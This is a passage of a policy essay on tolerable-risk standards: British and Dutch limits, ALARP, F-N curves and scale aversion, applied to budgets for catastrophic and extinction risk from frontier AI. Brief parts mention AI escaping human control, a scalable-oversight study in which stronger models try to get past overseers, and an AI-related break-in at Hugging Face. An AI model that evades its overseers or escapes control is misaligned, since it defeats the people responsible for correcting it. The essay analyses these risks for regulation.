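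The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE would normally refuse an activity in the top region whatever its benefits, and would not usually ask for more precautions in the bottom one. The middle region is the tolerable one, where people live with a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided someone keeps it under control. HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one, which people are prepared to take more or less as it is.

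| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | How HSE arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | A figure from a later inquiry, which HSE thought new stations could achieve |
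| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the "broadly acceptable" region | Close to the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE's reasoning resembled Starr's. It looked at the large groups of workers at highest risk and set the limit just above their level, so that only small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE also considered what industry could achieve. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. HSE adopted this limit for new nuclear stations because it was "broadly achievable and measurable", but kept the looser limit for large industrial plants in general.

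HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates were less than a tenth of the workers' limit. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year.

HSE relies mainly on a rule with no number in it. Within the tolerable region, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The numerical limits are guidelines that HSE applies with "commonsense", but the duty to do what is reasonably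 practicable is law, and employers can be prosecuted for neglecting it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually doesn't calculate the balance between cost and risk. It starts from established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine, and assumes that the balance was right when the industry adopted that practice. For a new hazard with no established practice, HSE has to examine the options from scratch. Frontier AI is closer to that case because its safeguards change from one model to the next.

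Outright bans are rare. In 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer that passes easily into the air, because nobody could control exposure reliably. It also banned raw lead glazes in pottery after manufacturers had found safer ones. But public concern can lead to strict controls even where the risk is far below the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although it noted in its consultation paper that the historical risk of death was low.

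HSE first published its numbers almost forty years ago, and its framework is now being criticised as too cautious. The interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the prime minister had set up to review nuclear rules, found that the way people interpret ALARP encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, set a national standard for tolerable risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

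### A price on small reductions in risk

To decide whether a precaution costs too much, a regulator may need to put a monetary value on preventing a death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls it the value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure it took from the transport department's appraisals of road schemes.

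The figure measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million for a reduction that would prevent one death among them on average.

Suppose that 5,000 people live beside a chemical works and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A blast wall would halve the risk:

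deaths prevented per year = 5,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.05

Over twenty years the wall would prevent one death, a benefit of £1 million. HSE's rules at the time discounted future benefits by 6% a year but also raised them by 4% a year to allow for growing incomes, which reduces the total to about £820,000. If the wall costs £1.5 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to build it, since a cost of less than twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed ratio, and it does not excuse a company because it can't afford the wall.

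The price put on averting a death is open to dispute. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death. An industry group proposed $100 per person-rem (a unit of total radiation dose across a population), which it equated with $1 million per life. The commissioners chose $1,000 per person-rem for their trial policy, or $10 million per life by the same conversion, although NRC staff later concluded that this figure also covered property damage. HSE doubled its figure for cancer deaths because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

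The burden of proof also matters. A British operator has to show that a precaution's cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, whereas the NRC has to show that an improvement beyond adequate protection is worth its cost. A British company could therefore have to build a protective wall that the NRC could not require of an American company, even with the same estimates and the same price per life.

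Cost-benefit analysis can justify any risk if the benefit is large enough. HSE therefore normally uses it only for risks in the tolerable region, and treats the result as one consideration among several. An upper limit on risk would be especially important for AI. Without one, a company that sincerely expects its next model to cure major diseases could justify an enormous risk to everyone else, and the expected cures would be as hard to verify as the risk.

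### No worse than what exists

French transport regulators avoided choosing a number for metros, trams and similar systems by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This rule is called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". The European railway standard EN 50126 lists GAMAB among the principles that a railway may use to judge risk, and a French decree of 2003 made a version of it binding for urban transport.

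The word "overall" lets designers make one hazard worse if they reduce others enough to compensate. Suppose an existing metro has 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, half from collisions and half from accidents at the platform edge. A driverless line might reduce collision deaths to 0.2 but raise platform deaths to 1.5, because no driver is watching the doors. The line would pass because its total is 1.7. If the total were 2.1, it would fail, and the designers would have to add something like platform screens before the prefect, the state's local representative, would let it open. The limit therefore constrains the design, even though the number comes from the older system.

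The rule assumes that the benefit of public transport justifies its present risks. Fischhoff's objection applies fully here, since passengers may never have thought the old metro was safe enough. The total risk also rises with every new line, even if each is as safe as the last. This increase is easier to defend for a metro than for AI, because each new line serves additional passengers and may take some of them out of cars, which are more dangerous.

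GAMAB resembles the clauses that let AI companies compare their models with a competitor's, but railway regulators are stricter about the comparison. Under EU rules from 2013, a railway can use an existing system as its reference only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two systems must also have similar functions and operate in similar conditions. A rival's poorly protected model, released a few months earlier, would not qualify as a reference, and it is unclear whether any frontier model has been in use long enough to qualify.

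### What these regulators had that AI may lack

All these methods draw on records of past harm. HSE could look up how many roofers and miners died each year, and French regulators could count deaths on an existing metro. Reactor accidents are too rare to count this way, but engineers could estimate their likelihood from data on pump and valve failures, though such estimates have had a mixed record. For AI, regulators could probably apply these methods to some ordinary harms with useful records, such as fraud and common cyberattacks, but no records exist for catastrophes that kill thousands of people or more.

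When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If the benefits cannot justify the risk, HSE considers a ban. A regulator that followed this procedure for AI would not set a probability limit, at least until estimates of likelihood improved.

The designs were also fairly stable. A reactor or metro runs for decades, so a target can still be useful even if a regulator spends years setting it. The NRC took seven years to settle its goals, and seven years after that it abandoned its attempt to define a large release. Frontier developers replace their models several times in such a period, so a limit based on one generation's behaviour may not fit the next.

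Regulators could also identify who was in danger. The NRC drew circles of one and ten miles around each plant, and HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person who lives at a given spot or works a given job. People in those places can object at an inquiry, and planners can keep new houses away from the hazard. The people endangered by a training run can't be identified by location in this way, because the model may help a criminal on another continent.

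The hazards these regulators dealt with could also kill only a limited number of people, and this may be the hardest difference to overcome. A limit on individual risk makes sense when only the people near a plant face the danger. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk is the probability of the accident. HSE's upper limit for the public would then allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year, and the NRC's much stricter limit for early deaths would allow 1 in 2 million. Neither regulator intended its limit for such accidents. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but it warns that even this may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

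## Giving large accidents extra weight

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between a factory that might kill one neighbour and one that might kill a thousand at once. Regulators who care about the difference also set limits on accidents by size, as HSE did for accidents that kill 50 people or more. Some go further and require the frequency of accidents to fall faster than the death toll rises. This is scale aversion, which means counting one large accident as worse than many smaller accidents with the same total deaths. The amount of extra weight given to size matters little for a chemical works, but it makes an enormous difference to the limit for an accident that could kill everyone.

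### Reading an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows how often accidents of different sizes may happen. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

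Suppose that an invented chemical site could have only three kinds of fatal accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001051 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.000051 |
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

The last column gives the heights of the F-N curve. The frequency of accidents that would kill 50 people or more is the sum of the frequencies of the explosion and the toxic cloud, which is 0.000051 a year, or about 1 in 20,000.

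A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, usually with the formula

F(N) = C / N<sup>a</sup>

Here C sets the height of the line and a sets its steepness. A site passes if no part of its curve rises above the line. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the frequency multiplied by the deaths is constant along the line (Høj, *F-N Criterion lines*). With a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* calls the first line risk neutral and the second risk averse.

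If a site's curve ran exactly along a line with a = 1, accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people would cause about as many deaths on average as accidents that kill between 10 and 100. With a = 2, the larger accidents would cause only about a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

### The British and Dutch limits

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure is based on the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. An official advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for transporting dangerous substances.

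The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as everything one company controls on one site, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company therefore can't meet it by assessing each storage tank separately. HSE gives the criterion for only one death toll, and leaves how to extend it to others to a separate technical discussion.

The Dutch government drew a whole line, which Ale (2005), in *Risk is of all Time*, traces to the late 1970s, when the country expected to use much more liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). After a tanker exploded at a filling station in 1978, without hurting anyone, the chief environmental inspector limited how many people could live or work near such stations. The limits allowed, for example, no houses within 25 metres and at most two between 25 and 50 metres.

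Officials combined these rules with a limit on individual risk of 1 in a million per year. That limit had a precedent in the country's sea defences. After the flood of 1953 killed almost two thousand people, a committee proposed dikes high enough that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. Ale reckons that a dike would actually collapse a tenth as often, and that a given person would drown in a tenth of those collapses, so that person's risk of drowning would be 1 in a million per year.

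Officials used the LPG rules and the individual limit to derive a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 people or more. Values for the slope, a, ranged from 1.2 to 2 in the literature. Officials chose 2, the steepest, to reflect an apparent public aversion to large disasters, which gives a line of 10<sup>−3</sup> / N<sup>2</sup> per year. At 50 deaths, this is 1 in 2.5 million per year, 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion. The invented chemical site easily meets the British limit but exceeds the Dutch line fivefold at 10 deaths and tenfold at 100.

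Dutch authorities could license a hazardous site even if its risk was above the line. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree published in the official gazette, required them to compare the site's risk with the line at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and to explain what they would do to reduce the risk and how people nearby could escape. Only the limit on individual risk was a hard legal limit. For roads, railways and waterways, Staatsblad (2013) published a line ten times more lenient.

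Local officials often treated the line as an absolute limit anyway. The environment ministry (VROM) complained about this in a letter to parliament, *Vierde Nationaal Milieubeleidsplan* (2006). It wanted officials to consider injuries, damage and the capacity of the emergency services as well as deaths.

The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's guide to the new environmental planning law, reports that an evaluation found the curve did not match how administrators and citizens think about danger. Under the new law, planners map the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors, and consider protection early in the design. They must still take the risk to groups into account, and Provincie Zuid-Holland wrote the old reference line into its own policy. In Britain,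 HSE consulted on revising its approach to such risks and convened a technical advisory group on the methods. The risk consultants Burnup and Smith report that companies still widely use HSE's 2001 document to decide what is tolerable.

### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

Either limit is easy to extend to human extinction. HSE's point determines C for a given a. With a = 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and dividing by 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per year. With a = 2, C is 2,500/5,000, or 0.5, and dividing by 8 billion squared gives about 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup> per year.

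| Limit line | 50 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE point, a = 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| HSE point, a = 1.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 730 million | 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| HSE point, a = 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| Dutch line, a = 2 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |

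Even the most lenient of these limits corresponds to one extinction in 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The invented budget at the start allows a 1 in 10,000 chance over ten years of an accident that kills a million people or more, which averages 1 in 100,000 per year. That is a thousand times looser than the first line in the table, although the budget covers every training run and HSE's criterion covers a single site.

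Ministers made a judgement about one industrial area and the people living around it, so these numbers don't represent British or Dutch policy on extinction. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident in HSE's criterion, so HSE's warning about using that criterion for burst dams applies far more strongly to extinction.

The result also depends almost entirely on the exponent. Raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the limit for extinction by a factor of 160 million, and raising it from 1 to just 1.2 lowers the limit more than fortyfold. Nobody chose these exponents for accidents that large. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the range where the Dutch authorities used their line, the choice between 1.2 and 2 changes the limit by a factor of only about 40.

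A limit for each site also makes more sense when accidents are local. If a country has a hundred chemical works, each endangers mainly its own neighbours, and an explosion at one leaves the rest of the country able to help. A hundred activities that could each cause extinction would all endanger the same people, so a regulator would have to start with a limit on the total risk rather than set each activity's limit separately.

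### Why size might matter in itself

The best argument for scale aversion is that a large enough disaster destroys what people need to recover from it. After a factory explosion, hospitals in the next town treat the injured and insurers pay for the damage. But if a large number of deaths were concentrated in one small country instead of spread across the world, its government might collapse. The Dutch ministry used this argument to justify its exponent in 2006, saying that larger accidents cause disproportionately greater disruption.

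*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review by the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), describes a thought experiment from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about three problems that a government could eliminate. The first has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Each comes to 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the 200 million risk first because he thinks losing that many people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

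Small accidents also give people a chance to learn. Ale recounts how a fire at an LPG store in Feyzin, France, killed 18 people in 1966 and drew new attention to the design of valves on pressure vessels. Three more accidents in the 1970s showed that Feyzin had not been a freak event, and safety policy followed. After each accident, there were still people who could investigate it and change the rules. If all the deaths happened in a single accident, people might learn the same lesson too late.

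Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and if those generations count, their absence may be most of the loss. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by multiplying a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life. He deliberately set a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others consider even this total much too small.

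But these arguments don't directly support an exponent of 2. They are mostly about harms that a death count leaves out, such as lost institutions and lost descendants. A regulator could estimate those harms and add them to the total, but if it also squares the number of deaths, it may count those harms twice.

In a related objection, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on deaths alone can predict an accident's effect on society, because people also treat an accident as a signal of what may come next. A train crash can kill many people without changing much, since people already understand what trains can do, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can have vast consequences if it suggests that worse ones are likely. Three Mile Island transformed nuclear regulation without a large death toll. On this view, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face deserves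 far more attention than its harm alone would justify, and an F-N curve would not show it.

### How a limit line can contradict itself

A regulator with good reasons for scale aversion may still not want to express it as a line. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such lines can produce unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. This happens because the whole curve must stay under the line to pass, so only the point where it comes closest to the line, or rises furthest above it, affects the result. Rheinberger and Treich call this a minimax rule because it ranks options only by their worst point.

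To see how this can go wrong, take a line of 0.01/N and two invented plants. Plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 per year. It fails, because the limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000. Plant B has three possible accidents:

- one that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 9 in 10,000 per year
- one that kills 100, with a frequency of 9 in 100,000
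- one that kills 1,000, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.

Plant B's curve touches the line at all three sizes but never crosses it, so the plant passes. Yet it would kill an average of 0.028 people per year, compared with 0.011 for plant A. Scale aversion can't justify this result, because plant B can also have the largest accident.

The inconsistency is more serious for AI. Suppose one plant design has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 1.5 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000. Each is 50% over the line, so the regulator rejects both. The company then decides to choose between them by tossing a coin, and applies for approval before the toss. This halves the chance of each accident, which puts the combined curve below the line everywhere, so the regulator approves. Either way, the company will build a plant that the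 regulator has already found intolerable.

A company that starts a training run is in much the same position, because it doesn't know which model it will get. A run could pass an F-N test before training even if every model it might produce would fail the same test afterwards.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents after each is given a weight. For example, a regulator could weight an accident that kills N people as N<sup>1.2</sup>, multiply each weight by the accident's probability and add up the results. This allows scale aversion while counting every possible accident. It also removes the coin-toss problem, since the average of two scores that are both too high is still too high. The regulator has to defend its weights openly, which is harder than drawing a line but more honest.

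### The conflict with fairness

Scale aversion can also conflict with sharing risk fairly, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose two people face a combined risk of one expected death. If each has an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance that both die. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, they can't both die. A regulator that wanted only to avoid the larger death toll would have to choose the second arrangement, which is plainly less fair.

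Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent, but fairness can also favour shared risks. One of Rheinberger and Treich's examples compares two coin tosses. In the first, two people either both live or both die. In the second, exactly one of them dies, and the coin decides which. Each person has a 50% chance of death in both cases. A scale-averse regulator would prefer the second toss because only one person can die, while someone who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer the first.

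The economist Thomas Schelling gave a more human reason for the same preference. If a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one, Schelling would encourage them to fly together. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others. The American president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. The right choice depends on what the survivors would lose, which the number of deaths doesn't measure.

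### What people choose in experiments

The Dutch officials assumed that the public was averse to large disasters, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said much the same in 1975. Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against this idea than for it. Their table has 19 results from experiments in which people made choices about other people's lives. In 13, people tended to accept the risk of a larger accident. Three showed an aversion to large accidents, and three were mixed.

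Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues had earlier asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

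Rheinberger (2010) estimated an exponent of 0.84 from people's choices about road accidents. At that value, an accident that kills 100 people counts only as much as about 48 accidents that kill one person each.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one wanted to give everyone the same dose rather than give half of them a double dose and the rest nothing. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting a wider spread of possible death tolls, which is technically right. But both options had ten expected deaths, and the standard deviation was 3.00 for the equal doses and 2.96 for the unequal ones. People were surely responding to the obvious unfairness, not to a difference in spread that hardly anyone would notice.

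Wording also affects whether people choose a certain outcome or a gamble with lives. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were stated as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were stated as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. When Druckman (2001) mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

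The results that do show scale aversion have their own explanations. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) found that 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one anonymous person rather than expose 100 people to a 1 in 100 risk each, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, who were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their jobs. The study most relevant to AI may be by Itaoka and colleagues (2006), who found scale aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents that could kill thousands. People may well react differently to a dreaded and unfamiliar technology than to roads.

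Most of the experiments involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. All were hypothetical, and participants usually did not have to consider what safety would cost. The largest case was Sunstein's, with up to 200 million deaths, and even that would leave most of humanity alive. The experiments are a good reason not to justify an exponent of 2 by appealing to public opinion, but a regulator can't infer from them how people would weigh extinction.

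### What still applies to extinction

The arguments about recovery and learning apply fully to extinction. No outside hospital or government could help, and no one would be left to hold an inquiry and correct a limit that had proved too loose. This justifies a stricter limit than one would get by reducing the tolerated risk of a local accident in proportion to the number of deaths. How much stricter depends heavily on the weight given to future generations. Extinction would mean eight billion deaths even if they are given no weight, but someone who gives them full weight may regard those deaths as a small part of the loss.

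The main objections to scale aversion are much weaker for extinction risks. Keeney's conflict between sharing risk fairly and avoiding large accidents matters less because spreading an extinction risk more widely can't make it fairer, although the benefits of the activity may still go to a few. Schelling's argument about grief would imply that killing everyone is better than killing almost everyone, which is a good reason not to extend it beyond a family. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's objection still matters for smaller accidents, which should count partly as warnings.

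A smooth line is still the wrong way to express the extra weight. With a = 2, the limit for an accident that kills everyone is only about 2% lower than the limit for one that kills 99% of people, even though the second would leave 80 million survivors who might rebuild. The reasons for treating extinction as special apply mostly to the difference between these two accidents, which the line barely reflects.

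Some risk managers say that ruinous outcomes must be insured against or eliminated, however unlikely they are. Nobody can insure humanity against extinction, so under this rule the risk of it would have to be eliminated. HSE also accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk at any probability. But Ale observes that, in practice, people accept any consequence if it is remote enough and the benefits are large enough. A limit of zero would also forbid any activity whose danger nobody could completely rule out. A regulator that allows frontier training at all would therefore do better to set a separate limit for extinction and judge survivable accidents by their weighted average harm.

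## Choosing a total for catastrophic AI risk

A regulator has to choose a total risk budget before it can give each training run a share. Arguments about the acceptable chance of human extinction have produced figures ranging from 1 in 10 billion per year to a one-time risk of 97%. Most of this range comes from disagreement about whose lives count and what people would gain, not about AI. The regulator also has to decide how bad an event must be to count against the total.

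### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The floor of more than 50 people in the American state laws started out higher. An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists New York's original floor as 100 deaths. An amendment then lowered New York's floor to match California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

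| Document | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

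OpenAI has two floors because its documents serve different purposes. It wrote the governance framework to meet its legal obligations, and warns there that its own *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophe differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a high floor so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

The floors also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. The state laws equate $1 billion in damage with harm to about 50 people, or $20 million per person. If OpenAI's higher floor means, say, 2,000 people or $200 billion, its rate is $100 million per person. A cyberattack that destroys property but kills nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe at a much lower dollar loss under the state laws.

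Both state laws treat harm as catastrophic only if it all comes from one incident, so a thousand separate poisonings carried out with a model's help, each with one victim, would not count. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as damage. These exclusions make the definition easier to apply, but a budget based on it would cover only part of the harm AI could do.

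A floor of 50 can look low in a disclosure law, where it makes companies examine a wide range of dangers, but high in a law about blocking models, where it stops the government from acting on any smaller danger. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the federal government block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm above this floor through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Officials would also have to establish that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe.

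The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the conditions an "absurdly high bar". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the government could still use its other powers and that the thresholds came directly from California law, but conceded that it might be time to reconsider them (Novara Media, *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests*, 2026). Anthropic has since promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

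The word "imminent" may matter more than the number 50. An official might struggle to call the danger imminent if a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually killing everyone, even though that amounts to 8 million expected deaths. The official could more easily block a model that was about to help someone attack a town of 60 people.

None of these floors includes a probability. Because extinction needs its own limit, a regulator has to choose at least two totals, one for extinction and one for disasters that most people would survive. The published arguments are mostly about extinction.

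### Borrowing a number from other hazards

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is at most 1 in 100 million. In a comment released with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he said this figure was in line with what regulators require of nuclear reactors. He contrasted it with the risks of up to one in three that AI companies admit to.

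Russell's limit is ten times stricter than the strictest of the reactor targets that *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compiles from several countries. Those targets range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year for core damage, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per year for a large release of radioactive material. They apply to one reactor at a time, so if the world had 400 reactors and each just met the strictest target, there would still be a 1 in 25,000 chance per year of a large release somewhere.

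The choice of unit can change a borrowed number just as much. Zamalloa-Chion lists a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for aircraft failures that would kill many people. For an AI system that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, that limit comes to about 1 in 114,000 per year. This is almost 900 times looser than Russell's figure, even though the hourly number is ten times smaller.

Analogy is more useful for setting a ceiling than for finding the right number. If a society won't let a reactor have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large release, which would probably kill far fewer than a million people, it would be strange to allow AI a greater chance of killing everyone. Anyone who rejects this argument has to claim either that AI's benefits are much larger than those of nuclear power or that regulators are far too strict with reactors. Both claims are respectable, but a company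 that made either one would be asking for an exception.

For anyone who believes the higher estimates of AI risk, the exact ceiling hardly matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Even spread over twenty years, that risk would be at least 0.5% per year, or fifty times the loosest reactor target.

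Zamalloa-Chion worries that such comparisons might lead companies to produce clever arguments that the chance of doom is 1 in 10 billion. On this view, the main thing to borrow from the listed industries is their caution. In most of them, engineers choose targets so low that failures almost never happen, and the failures that do happen probably come from people who didn't follow the standard.

### Compton's three in a million

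The first nuclear test provides another precedent. In 1942, physicists working on the American bomb worried that an explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and burn the whole planet. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

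The story is doubtful, though if true it would be a rare example of someone setting a limit on extinction risk and checking a project against it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and did some of the calculations, rejected the story in 1976 and insisted that ignition had been impossible, not merely improbable. In a Los Alamos report dated 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. They found that the losses were always larger, with a margin of safety, and gave no probability of ignition. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

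In 2025 the Guardian also reported the three in a million figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Neither figure was especially cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

The physicist Max Tegmark named the "Compton constant" after Compton. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, defines it as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humanity losing control of the Earth. The paper tests one safety plan, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, by having models play four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), the plan worked about 52% of the time in the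 most favourable game. Tegmark estimates that the constant is above 90%.

The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, so it doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system, as the designers of the atomic bomb did. The best objection is that the bomb's designers had a theory of what they feared. They could compare two rates of energy flow, whereas nobody has an equation for whether a model will act against its developers.

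William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, draws a similar lesson in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Saunders could accept the bomb test as it happened, because the evidence was overwhelming, but thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. Saunders ranks evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and doubts AI developers can reach the level of precise physical theory. If that is right, the same numerical limit would be much harder to apply to a training run than to the bomb.

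### Counting expected deaths

The physicist Adrian Kent made the most careful argument for very small limits in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which some people feared might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making large numbers of stars explode.

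From this evidence, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million, which they considered reassuring. Kent multiplied it by the world's population:

6 billion people × 1/50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

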